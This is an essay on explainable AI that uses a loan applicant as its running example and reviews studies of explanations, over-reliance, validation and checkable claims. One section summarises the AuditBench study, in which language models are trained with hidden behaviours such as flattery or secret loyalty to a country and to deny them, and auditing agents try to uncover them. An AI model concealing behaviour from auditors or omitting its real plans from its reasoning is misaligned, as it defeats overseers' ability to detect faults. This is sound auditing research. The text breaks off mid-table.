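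One-sided explanations had a lower false-trust rate (the share of accepted answers that were wrong) than the answer alone, but people who saw them accepted a larger share of the wrong answers. Both results are possible because these people accepted more answers overall. The 25 people who saw one-sided explanations judged 200 answers, 100 of which were wrong. They accepted 132 answers (66%), of which 58 (43.9%) were wrong, so they accepted 58% of the wrong answers. People who saw the answer alone accepted 57.3% of answers, of which 47.3% were wrong. These wrongly accepted answers made up 27.1% of all answers, or about 54% of the wrong ones.

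The one-sided explanation raised acceptance of right answers by about 14 points and of wrong answers by about 4. The false-trust rate fell because wrong answers made up a smaller share of all accepted answers.

An auditor who wants to know how likely an approved decision is to be wrong needs the false-trust rate, while a lender that wants its officers to catch errors needs the share of wrong answers they accept. The false-trust rate depends on how often the system is wrong, so it can't be carried over to a more accurate system. If only one answer in ten had been wrong, and people had accepted right and wrong answers each at the same rate as before, the false-trust rate would have been about 9% for the answer alone and 8% for the one-sided explanation.

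Several of the paper's conclusions don't fit these figures. Palod and colleagues write in their introduction that reasoning texts and explanations "significantly increased false trust" compared with the answer alone, but by their own definition, the answer alone had the highest rate of false trust. They suggest in a footnote that people who saw only the answer knew too little to tell right answers from wrong ones. If the explanations made up for that lack of knowledge, they must have been informative, whereas the abstract calls them "persuasive but not informative".

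The claim is better supported if "false trust" means accepting wrong answers, but it still fails for the full reasoning text, because people accepted the same share of wrong answers with it as without it. With the one-sided explanation, that share was only 4 points higher than with the answer alone, and the 95% intervals were wide (48% to 67% with the explanation and 44% to 64% with the answer alone). The researchers report no direct test between these two groups, so this experiment doesn't show whether one-sided explanations make people accept more wrong answers than no explanation does.

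Showing arguments for and against did best on both measures. People who saw them accepted significantly fewer wrong answers than people who saw one-sided explanations (p = 0.017), but not significantly fewer than people who saw only the answer (p = 0.156). They also made significantly more correct judgements than the answer-only group (p = 0.032). The researchers made 15 comparisons of this kind and mention no correction for multiple comparisons, so one of the two significant results could easily be due to chance.

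Palod and colleagues also describe this as the only condition in which people accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones than with the answer alone, but summaries of the reasoning did that too, by smaller margins. Giving both sides is worth testing again with more people. A loan officer might see the reasons for refusing Mara alongside the reasons to doubt the refusal, such as her high income and record of only one missed payment.

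In 83% of cases, people said that the one-sided explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, compared with 57% for the full reasoning text. But a different model had written the one-sided explanations from the question and the answer, without seeing DeepSeek R1's reasoning. People also accepted the most wrong answers with the one-sided explanations, so their ratings are a poor guide for a company choosing a format.

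### Other studies of reliance on language models

The disagreement between the two measures was not a quirk of one small experiment. The same thing happened in a larger one by Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, although they did not report a false-trust rate. They gave 308 people eight difficult factual questions, such as whether lungs or skin contain a higher percentage of water, with answers from a chatbot. Half the answers were wrong. Some came with an explanation, some with links to sources, some with both and some with neither. The last column of this table follows from the other two:

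| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False-trust rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 67.2% | 78.2% | 53.8% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 51.4% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 48.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 49.0% |

Explanations again lowered the false-trust rate, even though people accepted more wrong answers. Sources alone did better, because people accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones. When an explanation was added to the sources, people accepted more wrong answers than with sources alone. Kim and colleagues chose questions that most people get wrong, which is why people found the wrong answers more convincing than the right ones. The percentages would probably be better for ordinary questions.

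Some explanations did help people reject wrong answers, because they contained inconsistencies. One wrong answer said that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, while its explanation gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People accepted 69.7% of wrong answers when the explanation was inconsistent, compared with 83.3% when it was consistent (p = 0.002). But only three of the twelve explanations of wrong answers contained an inconsistency, so this result depends on very few examples.

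These explanations argued that an answer was correct but did not describe how the chatbot had reached it. The equivalent in lending would be a paragraph about why people who miss payments are bad risks. The equivalent of a source would be a link to Mara's payment record, where the officer could check whether she missed a payment. The link would help only if officers opened it, and 189 of the 308 people in the experiment never opened a source. When the chatbot was wrong, people who had opened a source were right more often than those who had not (37.0% of the time against 24.2%), though they may have been more careful people.

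Missing information is harder to notice than a contradiction. For *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), Park, Deng and colleagues showed 800 people a picture and a short moral scenario, with an AI's verdict and its reasoning. They had planted errors in some of the reasoning, and asked each person whether it contained one:

| Reasoning | People who reported an error | Average trust (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
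| No planted error | 15.5% | 3.23 |
| A missing step | 39.4% | 2.86 |
| A contradiction | 69.0% | 2.33 |
| An invented detail | 66.3% | 2.22 |

Trust correlated strongly with agreement with the verdict (r = 0.82) and negatively with reporting an error (r = −0.45). Park and colleagues infer that people trust an AI because they like its verdict, whatever the quality of its reasoning. The negative correlation is weak evidence for that, because sensible readers would also lose trust in reasoning once they found a mistake in it. Average trust did fall when the reasoning was flawed, most of all when it included invented details.

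The results for missing steps are more worrying, since about 60% of people failed to report them and trust fell only slightly. Confident wording such as "it is evident that" also made people less likely to report errors than neutral wording did, without changing how much they said they trusted the system. A lender that tested confident wording with a trust questionnaire would miss this harm. Participants were also directly asked to look for errors, which a busy loan officer may not be.

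Explanations that reveal an answer's flaws can help people choose better. In *Trust Me on This* (2026), Łajewska and Balog asked crowd workers which they trusted more, a good answer or a limited one. They then showed the same pair again with truthful explanations, which revealed, for example, that an answer had no traceable source or covered only one aspect of the question. The workers preferred the better answer in 84 of 300 comparisons before they saw the explanations and in 165 afterwards.

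This is a large change, but only 21 people took part, and six of them did all the tasks. The explanations also came close to stating which answer to choose. Even so, workers did not prefer the better answer in 135 of the 300 comparisons. Some preferred the limited answer because it was clearer or gave more practical advice.

Warnings can also make people more sceptical of advice without making them better at telling good advice from bad. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) reports an experiment in which 400 people solved logic and estimation problems with a language model's advice. The experiment tested a standing disclaimer, highlights on uncertain words, and advice that only implied the answer. All three reduced overreliance in at least some versions of the task but generally did not improve appropriate reliance. A lender that measured only how many wrong automated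 decisions its officers followed might consider such a warning a success, even if the officers had also started to overrule good decisions.

### When building trust is a legitimate aim

Too little trust can do as much harm as too much, though the studies above mostly treat too much as the danger. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) reports evidence that some people hesitate to accept a model's predictions even when the model is much more accurate than humans, and even when it comes with explanations. In the apartment-price experiments, people would also have done better, on average, to accept the model's price. Jacovi and colleagues count raising trust in a trustworthy system as a proper aim of explanation, along with raising *distrust* in an untrustworthy one.

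The argument is strongest when the system is much better than the people who review it. Suppose a system gets 90 of 100 loan decisions right, but suspicious officers overrule it often. A training course persuades them to follow it more:

| | Right decisions followed (of 90) | Wrong decisions followed (of 10) | Final decisions that are right (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the course | 60 | 5 | 65 |
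| After the course | 81 | 8 | 83 |

The officers now catch fewer of the system's mistakes, but they make far fewer of their own, and more applicants get the right decision. The rise in overreliance from five cases to eight would be an odd reason to object to the course.

In *"Explanation" is Not a Technical Term*, Gilpin, Paley and colleagues (2022) object to trust as a goal because it directs attention to the user instead of to making the system good. They warn that a system can become "trusted without being trustworthy", and compare this to dark patterns, design tricks that lead people to act against their own interests. Marketing can have the same effect on whole organisations. The company that wants more trust in its system usually also decides whether the system deserves it. The same course would probably have persuaded the officers just as well if the system had been right only half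 the time.

This is a good reply to trust-building in general, but not in every case. The lender can meet it by first establishing that the system makes better decisions than its officers do, using evidence that doesn't come from the explanations. It can then try the course on officers who work with a deliberately worse version of the formula, using old or invented applications so that no real applicant is harmed. If they come to trust that version just as much, the course produces trust whether or not the formula deserves it. Atf and Lewis describe a similar distinction between "trust enforcement", which presents selected facts to make people trust a system, and "trust empowerment", which gives people all the relevant information and lets them decide. They also suggest that designers focus on trustworthiness, which designers can control more directly than trust.

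Unlike the officers, Mara can't follow or overrule the formula, but she can reasonably ask whether the formula and the officer together deserve her trust. *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI* (Ferrario and Loi, 2022) treats this as a separate kind of trust. It defines trust as relying on something with little or no monitoring, and argues that explainability doesn't contribute to the user's trust in an AI. That is plausible for the officer, who is still monitoring the system if he or she reads the explanation of every refusal. But if explanations help the user catch mistakes, they may give the public a reason to trust the AI and its user as a pair.

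Ferrario and Loi reach the seemingly paradoxical conclusion that the public can trust an AI only if it trusts the AI's users not to trust the AI completely. Mara's lender could support a claim that its officers meet this condition with the results of a reliance test, which measures how many of the AI's right decisions they follow and how many wrong ones they overrule, with and without the explanation. A high trust score among the officers would not reassure Mara, because it could mean that none of them would question her refusal.

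## Testing safety and reliability: what explanations can and cannot show

A reliance test can show what share of the system's mistakes the officers catch, but not how many mistakes there are or how much harm they do. Those are questions about the decision system's reliability and safety, and *Bridging the Disciplinary Gap in Explainable AI* treats explanations only as a way to learn about such properties. *Establishing and Evaluating Trustworthy AI* (Kowald, Scher and colleagues, 2024) also lists "transparency and explainability" separately from "robustness and accuracy", the requirement that a model keep performing well, including in unexpected circumstances.

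### Sixty defaults in two hundred loans

Suppose Mara's lender has published its formula and everybody understands it, but 60 of the 200 borrowers it approved last year have defaulted. Nothing is wrong with the explanation, but someone had to count the defaults to discover that the lending is bad.

A default rate of 30% means little until someone attaches costs to it. If the lender earns £1,000 on each loan that a borrower repays and loses £5,000 on each default, it loses money on any group in which more than one borrower in six defaults. It should also look at different groups separately. Since the formula can't tell people who have never borrowed from people who paid every bill, the obvious split is by payment history:

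| Borrowers | Loans | Defaults | Default rate | Lender's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a payment history | 120 | 16 | 13% | +£24,000 |
| With no payment history | 80 | 44 | 55% | −£184,000 |
| All | 200 | 60 | 30% | −£160,000 |

The formula works tolerably for the first group and very badly for the second. The first group is profitable now, but if a recession raised its default rate from 13% to 20%, the lender would lose money on that group too. The lender could check for this in advance using repayment records from the last recession.

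The defaults harm the borrowers as well as the lender, because the borrowers now have debts they can't pay. *From Algorithm to Bedside*, a guide for doctors, lists seven questions to ask before trusting a clinical AI tool, none of which is about explaining an individual output. They include whether the tests covered similar patients, what the tool must outperform, and who bears the harm when it is wrong.

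The table also leaves out refused applicants such as Mara. The lender could approve a small random sample of them to estimate how many would have repaid, but a better explanation of her refusal wouldn't help with that estimate.

### The case for validation

Some researchers argue that medicine should ask for this kind of evidence and worry much less about explaining single decisions. *Why and How Should We Explain AI?* (Buijsman, 2023) reviews several versions of this argument, including one from the philosopher Alex John London. He points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without understanding how it worked, and they still aren't sure why lithium stabilises mood. But some treatments that doctors chose on theoretical grounds turned out to harm patients. London concludes that doctors should judge algorithms as they judge drugs, by testing whether they work.

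Buijsman replies that doctors can explain why they prescribe a drug even if they can't explain how it works. But their reason is often that the drug worked in trials, and a hospital could give the same reason for following a well-tested algorithm. Buijsman's better reply is that a diagnostic algorithm is more like a doctor than a drug, and other doctors can check a colleague's reasons for a diagnosis.

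The computer scientist Marzyeh Ghassemi takes a similar view to London's and warns that explanations may do harm, according to the University of Toronto's *Making AI more 'explainable' in health-care settings may lead to more mistakes*. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, a report on one of Ghassemi's talks, still recommends using explanations to audit and monitor systems for flaws and biases. An auditor looks for faults across many cases, whereas a doctor with one patient usually wants to know whether to accept one answer.

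### A pneumonia model that was accurate and dangerous

Validation can miss a serious fault if the test data have the same problem as the training data. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana, Lou and colleagues describe a project from the mid-1990s that tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die. The plan was to admit high-risk patients to hospital and treat low-risk patients as outpatients.

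Neural networks were the most accurate models, scoring 0.86 on one dataset compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a much simpler formula. The score is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived, so guessing would score 0.5. The researchers still judged the networks too risky and chose logistic regression.

They changed their minds because of a third kind of model, made of rules that people could read. One rule was that asthma *lowers* a pneumonia patient's risk of dying. This pattern was in the data because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. A hospital that used the rule to choose outpatients could have denied patients with asthma the care that was keeping them alive.

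An ordinary accuracy test would not reveal this. The patients in the test data had received the same intensive care, so a model that treats asthma as a good sign would probably score better than one that doesn't.

The researchers knew several ways to correct a network's mistake about asthma, but they rejected the networks because they couldn't tell what other mistakes needed correcting. For example, if pregnant women also received more aggressive treatment, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk. Logistic regression had made the same mistake about asthma, but the researchers could find the weight in that model and change it.

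Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the datasets, with 14,199 patients, and trained a more flexible model that people could still read. The model adds up values from graphs of risk, one for each fact about the patient and one for each of a few pairs of facts. It scored 0.857, slightly above logistic regression's 0.843. It also predicted lower risk for patients with asthma, chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspect that earlier or more aggressive care explains all three. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* adds heart disease to the list and notes that the rules from the 1990s had not covered it or chest pain, so those rules revealed only some of the problem even though they were easy to read.

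A defender of validation can reply that the model was right about the question its data could answer. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, partly agrees, calling the original model correct for insurers but in need of repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment. Testing a model for one use and then putting it to another would be a mistake. Reading the rule first was much safer than trying the model out on treatment decisions, which might have exposed the danger, but only after some asthma patients had gone without the care they needed.

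Still, the researchers could spot the bad rule only because they already knew that asthma is dangerous. Other patterns in the newer model are harder to judge. Its predicted risk jumps at about ages 67 and 86, and Caruana and colleagues can't say whether the jumps have real causes, such as retirement or different treatment of the very old, or are accidents of the data. They say a readable model raises questions that need further analysis.

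### Arguments that a good record is enough

The other arguments in Buijsman's review aim to show that people can do without explanations even when the stakes are high.

Robbins argues that an explanation is useful only to someone who already knows which considerations are acceptable, and that this person could write them into an ordinary program instead of using machine learning. Buijsman answers that people can recognise a cat, or a good driver, without being able to write down the rules they use. The pneumonia project supports Buijsman, since someone could know that the asthma rule was wrong without being able to write a formula that predicts deaths.

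Durán and Jongsma start from reliabilism, the philosophical view that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. They add that explaining a black box just moves the problem, because people then need grounds for believing the explanation. Buijsman replies that this doesn't always lead to an endless chain of justifications. For example, anyone with access to the system can test a counterfactual explanation by changing the input and seeing whether the decision changes. Buijsman's claim that heatmaps correctly represent part of a model's behaviour is too generous. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues found in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) that heatmaps tended to highlight a tag on an X-ray even when the model didn't rely on it.

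Krishnan would rather check directly for whatever people want from an explanation, and suggests using statistics on outcomes and checks of the training data to find discrimination. Buijsman accepts much of this, but points out that a system that performs well on average may still fail on unusual cases. Software can flag those cases, but it can't identify which of them the system handled sensibly.

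Buijsman suspects that whether explanations help people spot mistakes is partly an empirical question, and doesn't claim to have proved that explanations are necessary. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (2025) finds a compelling case against black boxes that act autonomously, but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations.

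### Looking for faults that nobody has pointed out

Some faults are obvious once an explanation reveals them. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0* (Longo, Brcic and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that recognised pictures of horses by a copyright watermark. Anyone who saw a heatmap highlighting the watermark would realise that something was wrong. But the paper warns that such faults can be much harder to spot in other kinds of data, such as biological sequences.

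*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether explanations protect clinicians from a faulty model. In the study, 457 clinicians received descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and judged how likely each of three possible causes was. They judged two cases without AI, then six with it. In three of the six, the predictions came from a deliberately biased model. About half the clinicians also saw explanations based on the X-ray image.

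| Help from AI | Change from unaided accuracy of 73.0%, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 |
| Standard model with explanations | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 |
| Biased model with explanations | −9.1 |

With the biased model, explanations improved the clinicians' accuracy by 2.3 points, which was not statistically significant (95% interval −2.7 to 7.2). The interval includes gains large enough to be useful, but even a gain of 7.2 points would have left the clinicians less accurate than they were without any AI.

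The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the explanations explicitly highlighted that the biased models used irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. The clinicians either didn't notice this or didn't know what to make of it.

Explanations may add little even when the model is good. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with AI predictions. Adding heatmaps raised it to 88.5%, but this further gain was not significant.

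A clinician has a patient to diagnose, so perhaps it is unfair to expect them to find faults in software too. Adebayo and colleagues gave people the job of assessing the model itself. They asked 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend a model that identified dog breeds. Some of the models relied on a planted shortcut, and the researchers warned only one group about possible shortcuts. The table gives the median answer on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"):

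| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heatmap | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the explanations was effective when people had no warning. Only people given both a warning and concept scores rejected the faulty model. Concept scores measure how much a model depends on an idea the user chooses, such as a striped pattern, so they work best for someone who already suspects the fault.

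The medians are slightly more encouraging than that conclusion. Without a warning, people with heatmaps or concept scores rated the faulty model one point below the sound one, while people with no explanation rated both the same. But the faulty model's median rating was still 3, the middle of the scale, and such a lukewarm recommendation might not stop anyone from using it.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that explanations contain significant information about unknown shortcuts, and proposes a way to measure it. The two results are compatible, because people may fail to extract information that a statistical test can find.

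Adebayo and colleagues also had to establish which of their models were faulty, and they did this without using explanations. They added the shortcut to images that lacked it and counted how often the model switched to the answer associated with it. They classed a model as faulty if it switched more than 85% of the time and as sound if it switched less than 10%. Anyone who suspects a particular shortcut can run the same test, and the result is easier to interpret than a heatmap.

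### Hidden behaviour in language models

AI companies want to know whether their language models have faults that ordinary tests don't reveal, such as a tendency to deceive users. They can read a model's reasoning text or examine its internal calculations, but with either method it is hard to know what to conclude if they find nothing.

A model's reasoning text is better for detecting safety problems than for ruling them out. A plan to deceive someone gives the company good reason to investigate, but the absence of one is weak reassurance because the model may have left it out. Anthropic acknowledged in 2025 that it had no viable dedicated tests of faithfulness, meaning whether the text reflects the model's actual reasoning.

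In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) measured how well various tools uncover hidden behaviour. They trained 56 versions of an open model, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country, and trained them not to disclose the behaviour when asked. An AI agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 then investigated each model and made ten guesses about its planted behaviour. One correct guess counted as success.

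| The agent's tools | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat alone | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus a tool that has the model continue many varied pieces of text | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus a tool that alters the model's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The most effective tool in the experiment did not use the model's internals. Tools that did use them helped with only some models. Among models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, and had received the weaker training against confessing, these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made almost no difference for models that had learned from examples of the behaviour. An auditor won't usually know how a hidden behaviour arose, so it is hard to predict whether these tools will help.

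Sheshadri and colleagues also found that some tools produced good clues when tested separately but didn't help the agent. Sometimes the agent hardly used the tool, and sometimes it couldn't separate the clues from the noise or work out what they meant. The clinicians who saw the heatmaps of bone density may have had the same trouble.

Success rates like these make it possible to say how reassuring a clean result is. Suppose that one model in ten has a hidden behaviour of this kind, and that the auditor never accuses a sound model. The best tool misses 42% of hidden behaviours, so the chance that a model has one after a clean result is

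(0.1 × 0.42) ÷ (0.1 × 0.42 + 0.9) ≈ 4.5%.

With chat alone it would be about 6.7%. Either audit is better than no audit, but neither would justify saying the model has no hidden behaviour.

The success rates could be higher with a stronger agent, or lower with a more capable model, which might hide its behaviour better. They also don't show how often the agent would wrongly flag a model with no hidden behaviour, because all 56 models had one.

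### When an explanation counts as evidence of safety

An explanation that points to a fault is a reason to test for that fault directly, and the test result is the evidence. If people examine an explanation and find no fault in the system, that is evidence of safety only if similar people using the same method have found deliberately planted faults of the same kind, and the safety claim states how often they did. In both cases, the lender still needs to know the error rates and the cost of the errors.

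Mara's lender could apply this rule by making several copies of its formula, planting a different fault in each, and asking its reviewers to find the faults. If they found only three out of ten, their approval of the real formula would be very weak evidence that it is sound.

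## Handling conflicts between goals and writing a claim that can be checked

If Mara's lender tests each goal separately, its letter will probably pass some tests and fail others. Fixing one failure can cause another, so the lender has to decide which goals to prioritize. Listing the points for every fact would make the letter more complete, but some readers would no longer understand it. Leaving out the missed payment might upset Mara less, but she would have nothing to act on.

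### Faithfulness and completeness in a music recommender

Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013), in *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, varied faithfulness and completeness separately to see what each does for readers. They built a program that recommended songs in two stages. It found listeners with similar tastes to the participant and collected the artists they played. Then 100 decision trees voted on which of those artists' songs the participant would like. Seventeen people with no background in computer science listened to up to eight songs each, with one of four sets of explanations on paper:

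| Version | Explanation of the choice of song | Similar listeners shown | Confidence figure | Overview of the process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful and complete | examples of the real trees | 15 | yes | yes |
| Middling on both | one tree that imitated them | 10 | yes | no |
| Faithful but incomplete | examples of the real trees | 5 | no | no |
| Complete but unfaithful | a one-feature rule that imitated them | 15 | yes | yes |

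After each song, a researcher asked participants why the program had recommended it. Participants scored from 0 to 10, based on how many correct statements they made minus how many incorrect ones.

Readers of the faithful and complete version got three of the four highest scores, and most readers of the middling version scored near the bottom. The researchers had expected the faithful and complete version to overwhelm people and the middling version to work best. Scores for the faithful but incomplete version were also among the worst. People with the complete but unfaithful version had the second-highest average score and found the explanations most worth the effort, but they gave the three lowest ratings for trust in them. One of these people couldn't understand why the sheets kept mentioning loudness and nothing else.

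Kulesza and colleagues conclude that completeness matters more than faithfulness, and they advise designers to cut faithfulness rather than completeness if users find full explanations too much effort. The evidence is too weak to support that advice, since only four or five people read each version of the explanation. The scoring also marked people wrong for saying that the program followed a single path through a decision tree. The middling version showed roughly that, so people who believed it lost points. In any case, EU and US law both require lenders to give true reasons, so lenders can't cut faithfulness.

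Every participant also assumed at some point that the program used information it didn't have, such as the singer's tone of voice, even though they all had a full list of its inputs. Mara could likewise suspect that the lender looked at her job or her neighbourhood. A lender that lists three facts in its letter should therefore add that the system used no others.

### When more detail lowers trust

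Kizilcec (2016), in *How Much Information?*, studied an online course in which students graded each other's essays and software adjusted the grades for harsh or careless graders. The experiment had 103 learners. Some saw only their final grade. Others also read how the software adjusted grades for bias and accuracy, and a third group got this explanation plus the original grades from their classmates. The table gives their average trust in the grading on a scale from 0 to 6:

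| What learners saw | Grade lower than expected | Grade about as expected |
|---|---|---|
| Grade only | 3.02 | 4.18 |
| Grade and explanation | 3.72 | 3.70 |
| Grade, explanation and original grades | 2.77 | 3.89 |

Kizilcec concludes that designers should give people neither too little information nor too much. The effect of the information depended on whether learners were disappointed (p = 0.035), but the paper reports no direct test of the drop in trust from 3.72 to 2.77. The trust score also included how well people said they understood the grading, so it mixes trustworthiness with understandability.

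Mara earns well and may have expected a loan, so she resembles the disappointed learners, but this experiment is a poor reason to keep details from her. A learner who discovers that the software changed her classmates' grades may be right to trust it less. A loss of trust counts against an explanation only if the system deserved the trust, and the experiment didn't test that.

### Faithful but unusable, or usable but unchecked

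Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026) argue in *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* that designers face a choice between faithful explanations that nobody can use and usable ones that only loosely reflect what the model did.

In one study, 166 people compared two explanations of a program that detects fake product reviews. One highlighted the words that had influenced the program. In the other, a language model listed reasons in plain English, for example that a reviewer had bought the same item as a Christmas present for a daughter and a birthday present for a son. People preferred the written reasons on all six ratings. On a scale from −2 to +2, where positive numbers favour the written reasons, the average was 1.31 for understandability and 1.33 for satisfaction.

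The experiment doesn't establish the conflict, because nobody checked whether either explanation was faithful to the program, and the ratings don't show whether people could use either one to predict the program's verdicts. The ratings of satisfaction and understandability had a correlation of about 0.99, so the questionnaire barely distinguished between them.

Naveed and colleagues acknowledge these limits and recommend testing both whether an explanation fits the model and whether people can use it to judge and contest a decision. A written reason might well pass both tests. Someone could start checking the reason about the presents by editing the review so that the two stories agree, then seeing whether the program's verdict changes.

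### How complete a justification has to be

Some conflicts disappear if the reader needs less than a full account. In *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, Zerilli (2022) argues that a person judging whether a decision was justified often needs only a brief explanation that lets them predict what the system will do in other cases.

People already accept explanations from each other that leave out most of the underlying process. A council that bans tall buildings can explain that it wanted to protect the area's recreational facilities, and nobody expects an account of what happened in the councillors' brains. One of Zerilli's machine learning examples is a network that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the picture. Using the snow was a tiny part of what happened inside the network, but knowing about it is enough to reject the classification.

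This suits Mara's case. The explanation "You need a high income and no missed payment" leaves out the points, the threshold and her address, but it still matches all eight decisions and lets her or a judge consider whether income and missed payments are fair grounds for refusing a loan. Zerilli accepts that people need a deeper explanation if the short one predicts badly, if nobody can make sense of the reason it gives, or if they want to repair the system. For example, a developer would need the formula to find a mistyped number in it.

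The argument is less convincing about faithfulness. Suppose a model scores prisoners on their age and criminal record, which are correlated with race, but an explanation cites race instead. Zerilli calls this explanation somewhat misleading but still valuable if it predicts the scores accurately. It could alert a campaigner to an unfair pattern, but it would be false if given to a prisoner as the reason for their score. A lender that likewise cited a factor its model did not use would break the EU rule that an explanation must describe the procedure "actually applied".

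Zerilli also leaves the required accuracy vague. Explanations of machine decisions should let people predict at least as well as they can from human decision-makers' explanations, but Zerilli concedes that it may be impossible to measure how well that is. A lender would therefore have to choose its own figure.

### What layered explanations can fix

A layered explanation begins with a short answer and lets readers open more detail. Mara's letter could state the rule and link to a page with the points for each fact. That page could link to the full formula and its test results.

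*How Much Detail Should a Training Data Explanation Include?* reports an experiment on this approach. People who opened a detailed explanation step by step took in much more than people who read a summary, with about the same mental effort. People given all the detail at once were not consistently better at criticising the training data than people given a summary. People found the summaries more comfortable to read, but this doesn't show that the summaries gave them enough information.

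Layers help with some conflicts much more than others:

| Conflict | Do layers remove it? |
|---|---|
| A small system's full workings are too much for one letter | mostly, because readers get the short answer first and can find the rest |
| Applicants and developers need different amounts of detail | yes, because each can stop at a different layer |
| A very large network's full workings are too much for anyone | no, because nobody could use the last layer |
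| Disclosure helps competitors and people who game the system | partly, because the lender can reserve some layers for an auditor |
| The true reason is unwelcome | no, because the lender could only postpone the bad news |
| Reasons that rise and fall together need a faithful, stable and complete ranking | no, because no such ranking exists |

Many people will never open the second layer, so the first must not mislead those who read it alone. "If you had not missed a payment, we would have approved the loan" is true for Mara, but she might tell a friend on a low income that a clean record is all anyone needs. *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI* (Xuan, Sokol and colleagues, 2025) proposes pairing explanations to keep readers from inferring things an explanation never stated. The lender could add that a clean record is not enough without a high income.

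The order of the layers matters for loan officers too. *From Opacity to Transparency*, a study of interviews scored by an algorithm, found that evaluators who could see the AI's scores relied on them too heavily and discounted their own judgement, although the scores did not distinguish honest interviewees from deceptive ones. This is another reason to ask loan officers for their own verdict before showing them the system's.

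For the remaining conflicts, the lender can first discard letters that are false or fail the simulation test, as it did with satisfaction. It can then prefer letters that cover more, and use readers' ratings to choose between letters that cover about the same amount. If it leaves something out to protect a secret or save reading time, it should say so.

### Six parts of a checkable claim

An outsider can check a claim about an explanation only if some possible result would show it to be false. The claim therefore needs to name:

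- the *decision system*, including the version and the threshold in use
- the *reader* who is supposed to benefit
- the *goal*
- the *measure* of success
- the *comparison group*, such as people who got no explanation
- the *threshold* for success, which the lender sets before the test

A claim about Mara's letter might read:

> Version 4 of our lending system approves scores of 70 or more. Refused applicants who read our March letter are at least 10 percentage points more accurate at predicting the system's decisions than refused applicants who read a letter of the same length without reasons. We measure accuracy on seven other applications, as the average of the success rates for refusals and approvals.

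The number of people in the test affects whether the lender can support this claim. Suppose the gain is 15 points and individual scores have a standard deviation of 20 points. With 200 people in each group, the 95% interval for the gain runs from about 11 to 19 points, which supports the claim. With 25 in each group, it runs from about 4 to 26. The true gain could be well under 10 points, so the lender would need to test more people before making the claim.

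### When a proxy is acceptable

The lender may not want to recruit hundreds of refused applicants every time it changes a letter. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, hold that the type of test should match the claim, and describe three levels of evaluation. The examples here apply them to lending:

- *Application-grounded*: the intended readers do the real task. Refused applicants read their own letters and work out what to do next.
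- *Human-grounded*: people do a simpler task that resembles the real one. Members of the public read letters to invented applicants and predict other decisions.
- *Functionally grounded*: nobody takes part. The lender uses a formal measure, such as the number of conditions in a rule, as a proxy for how easy the rule is to understand.

Doshi-Velez and Kim think a proxy is most appropriate after experiments with people have validated the type of explanation it measures. Suppose the lender has shown that applicants can use rules with up to three conditions. When it updates the formula, it can reasonably count the conditions in the new rule instead of running another experiment. It would need new evidence if it replaced the rules with charts, because counting conditions does not show whether people can read a chart.

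They also allow proxies when a method is still immature or when an experiment on people would be unethical. These are good reasons to postpone a human test, but until the lender runs one, it can claim only that the letter has three conditions, not that applicants understand it.

For some goals, the direct test doesn't involve people. Doshi-Velez and Kim ask whether a system can be presented in terms a human understands, so their best evidence comes from humans. But whether a missed payment caused Mara's refusal doesn't depend on any reader. Rerunning her application without the missed payment would test this, whereas asking a hundred people if the reason sounds right would be a bad proxy. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) cites researchers who worry that user studies favour simple explanations that match people's expectations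 over explanations that better reflect the model.

### The lender's sentence, rewritten

"Our lending system is explainable, so customers can trust it" can now become eight claims. All of them concern version 4 of the system, and the thresholds are only examples:

| Goal | Claim | Compared with | False if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | The formula and threshold on our website are the ones we use | the running system's results for all eight profiles and for applications with gaps | any score or decision differs |
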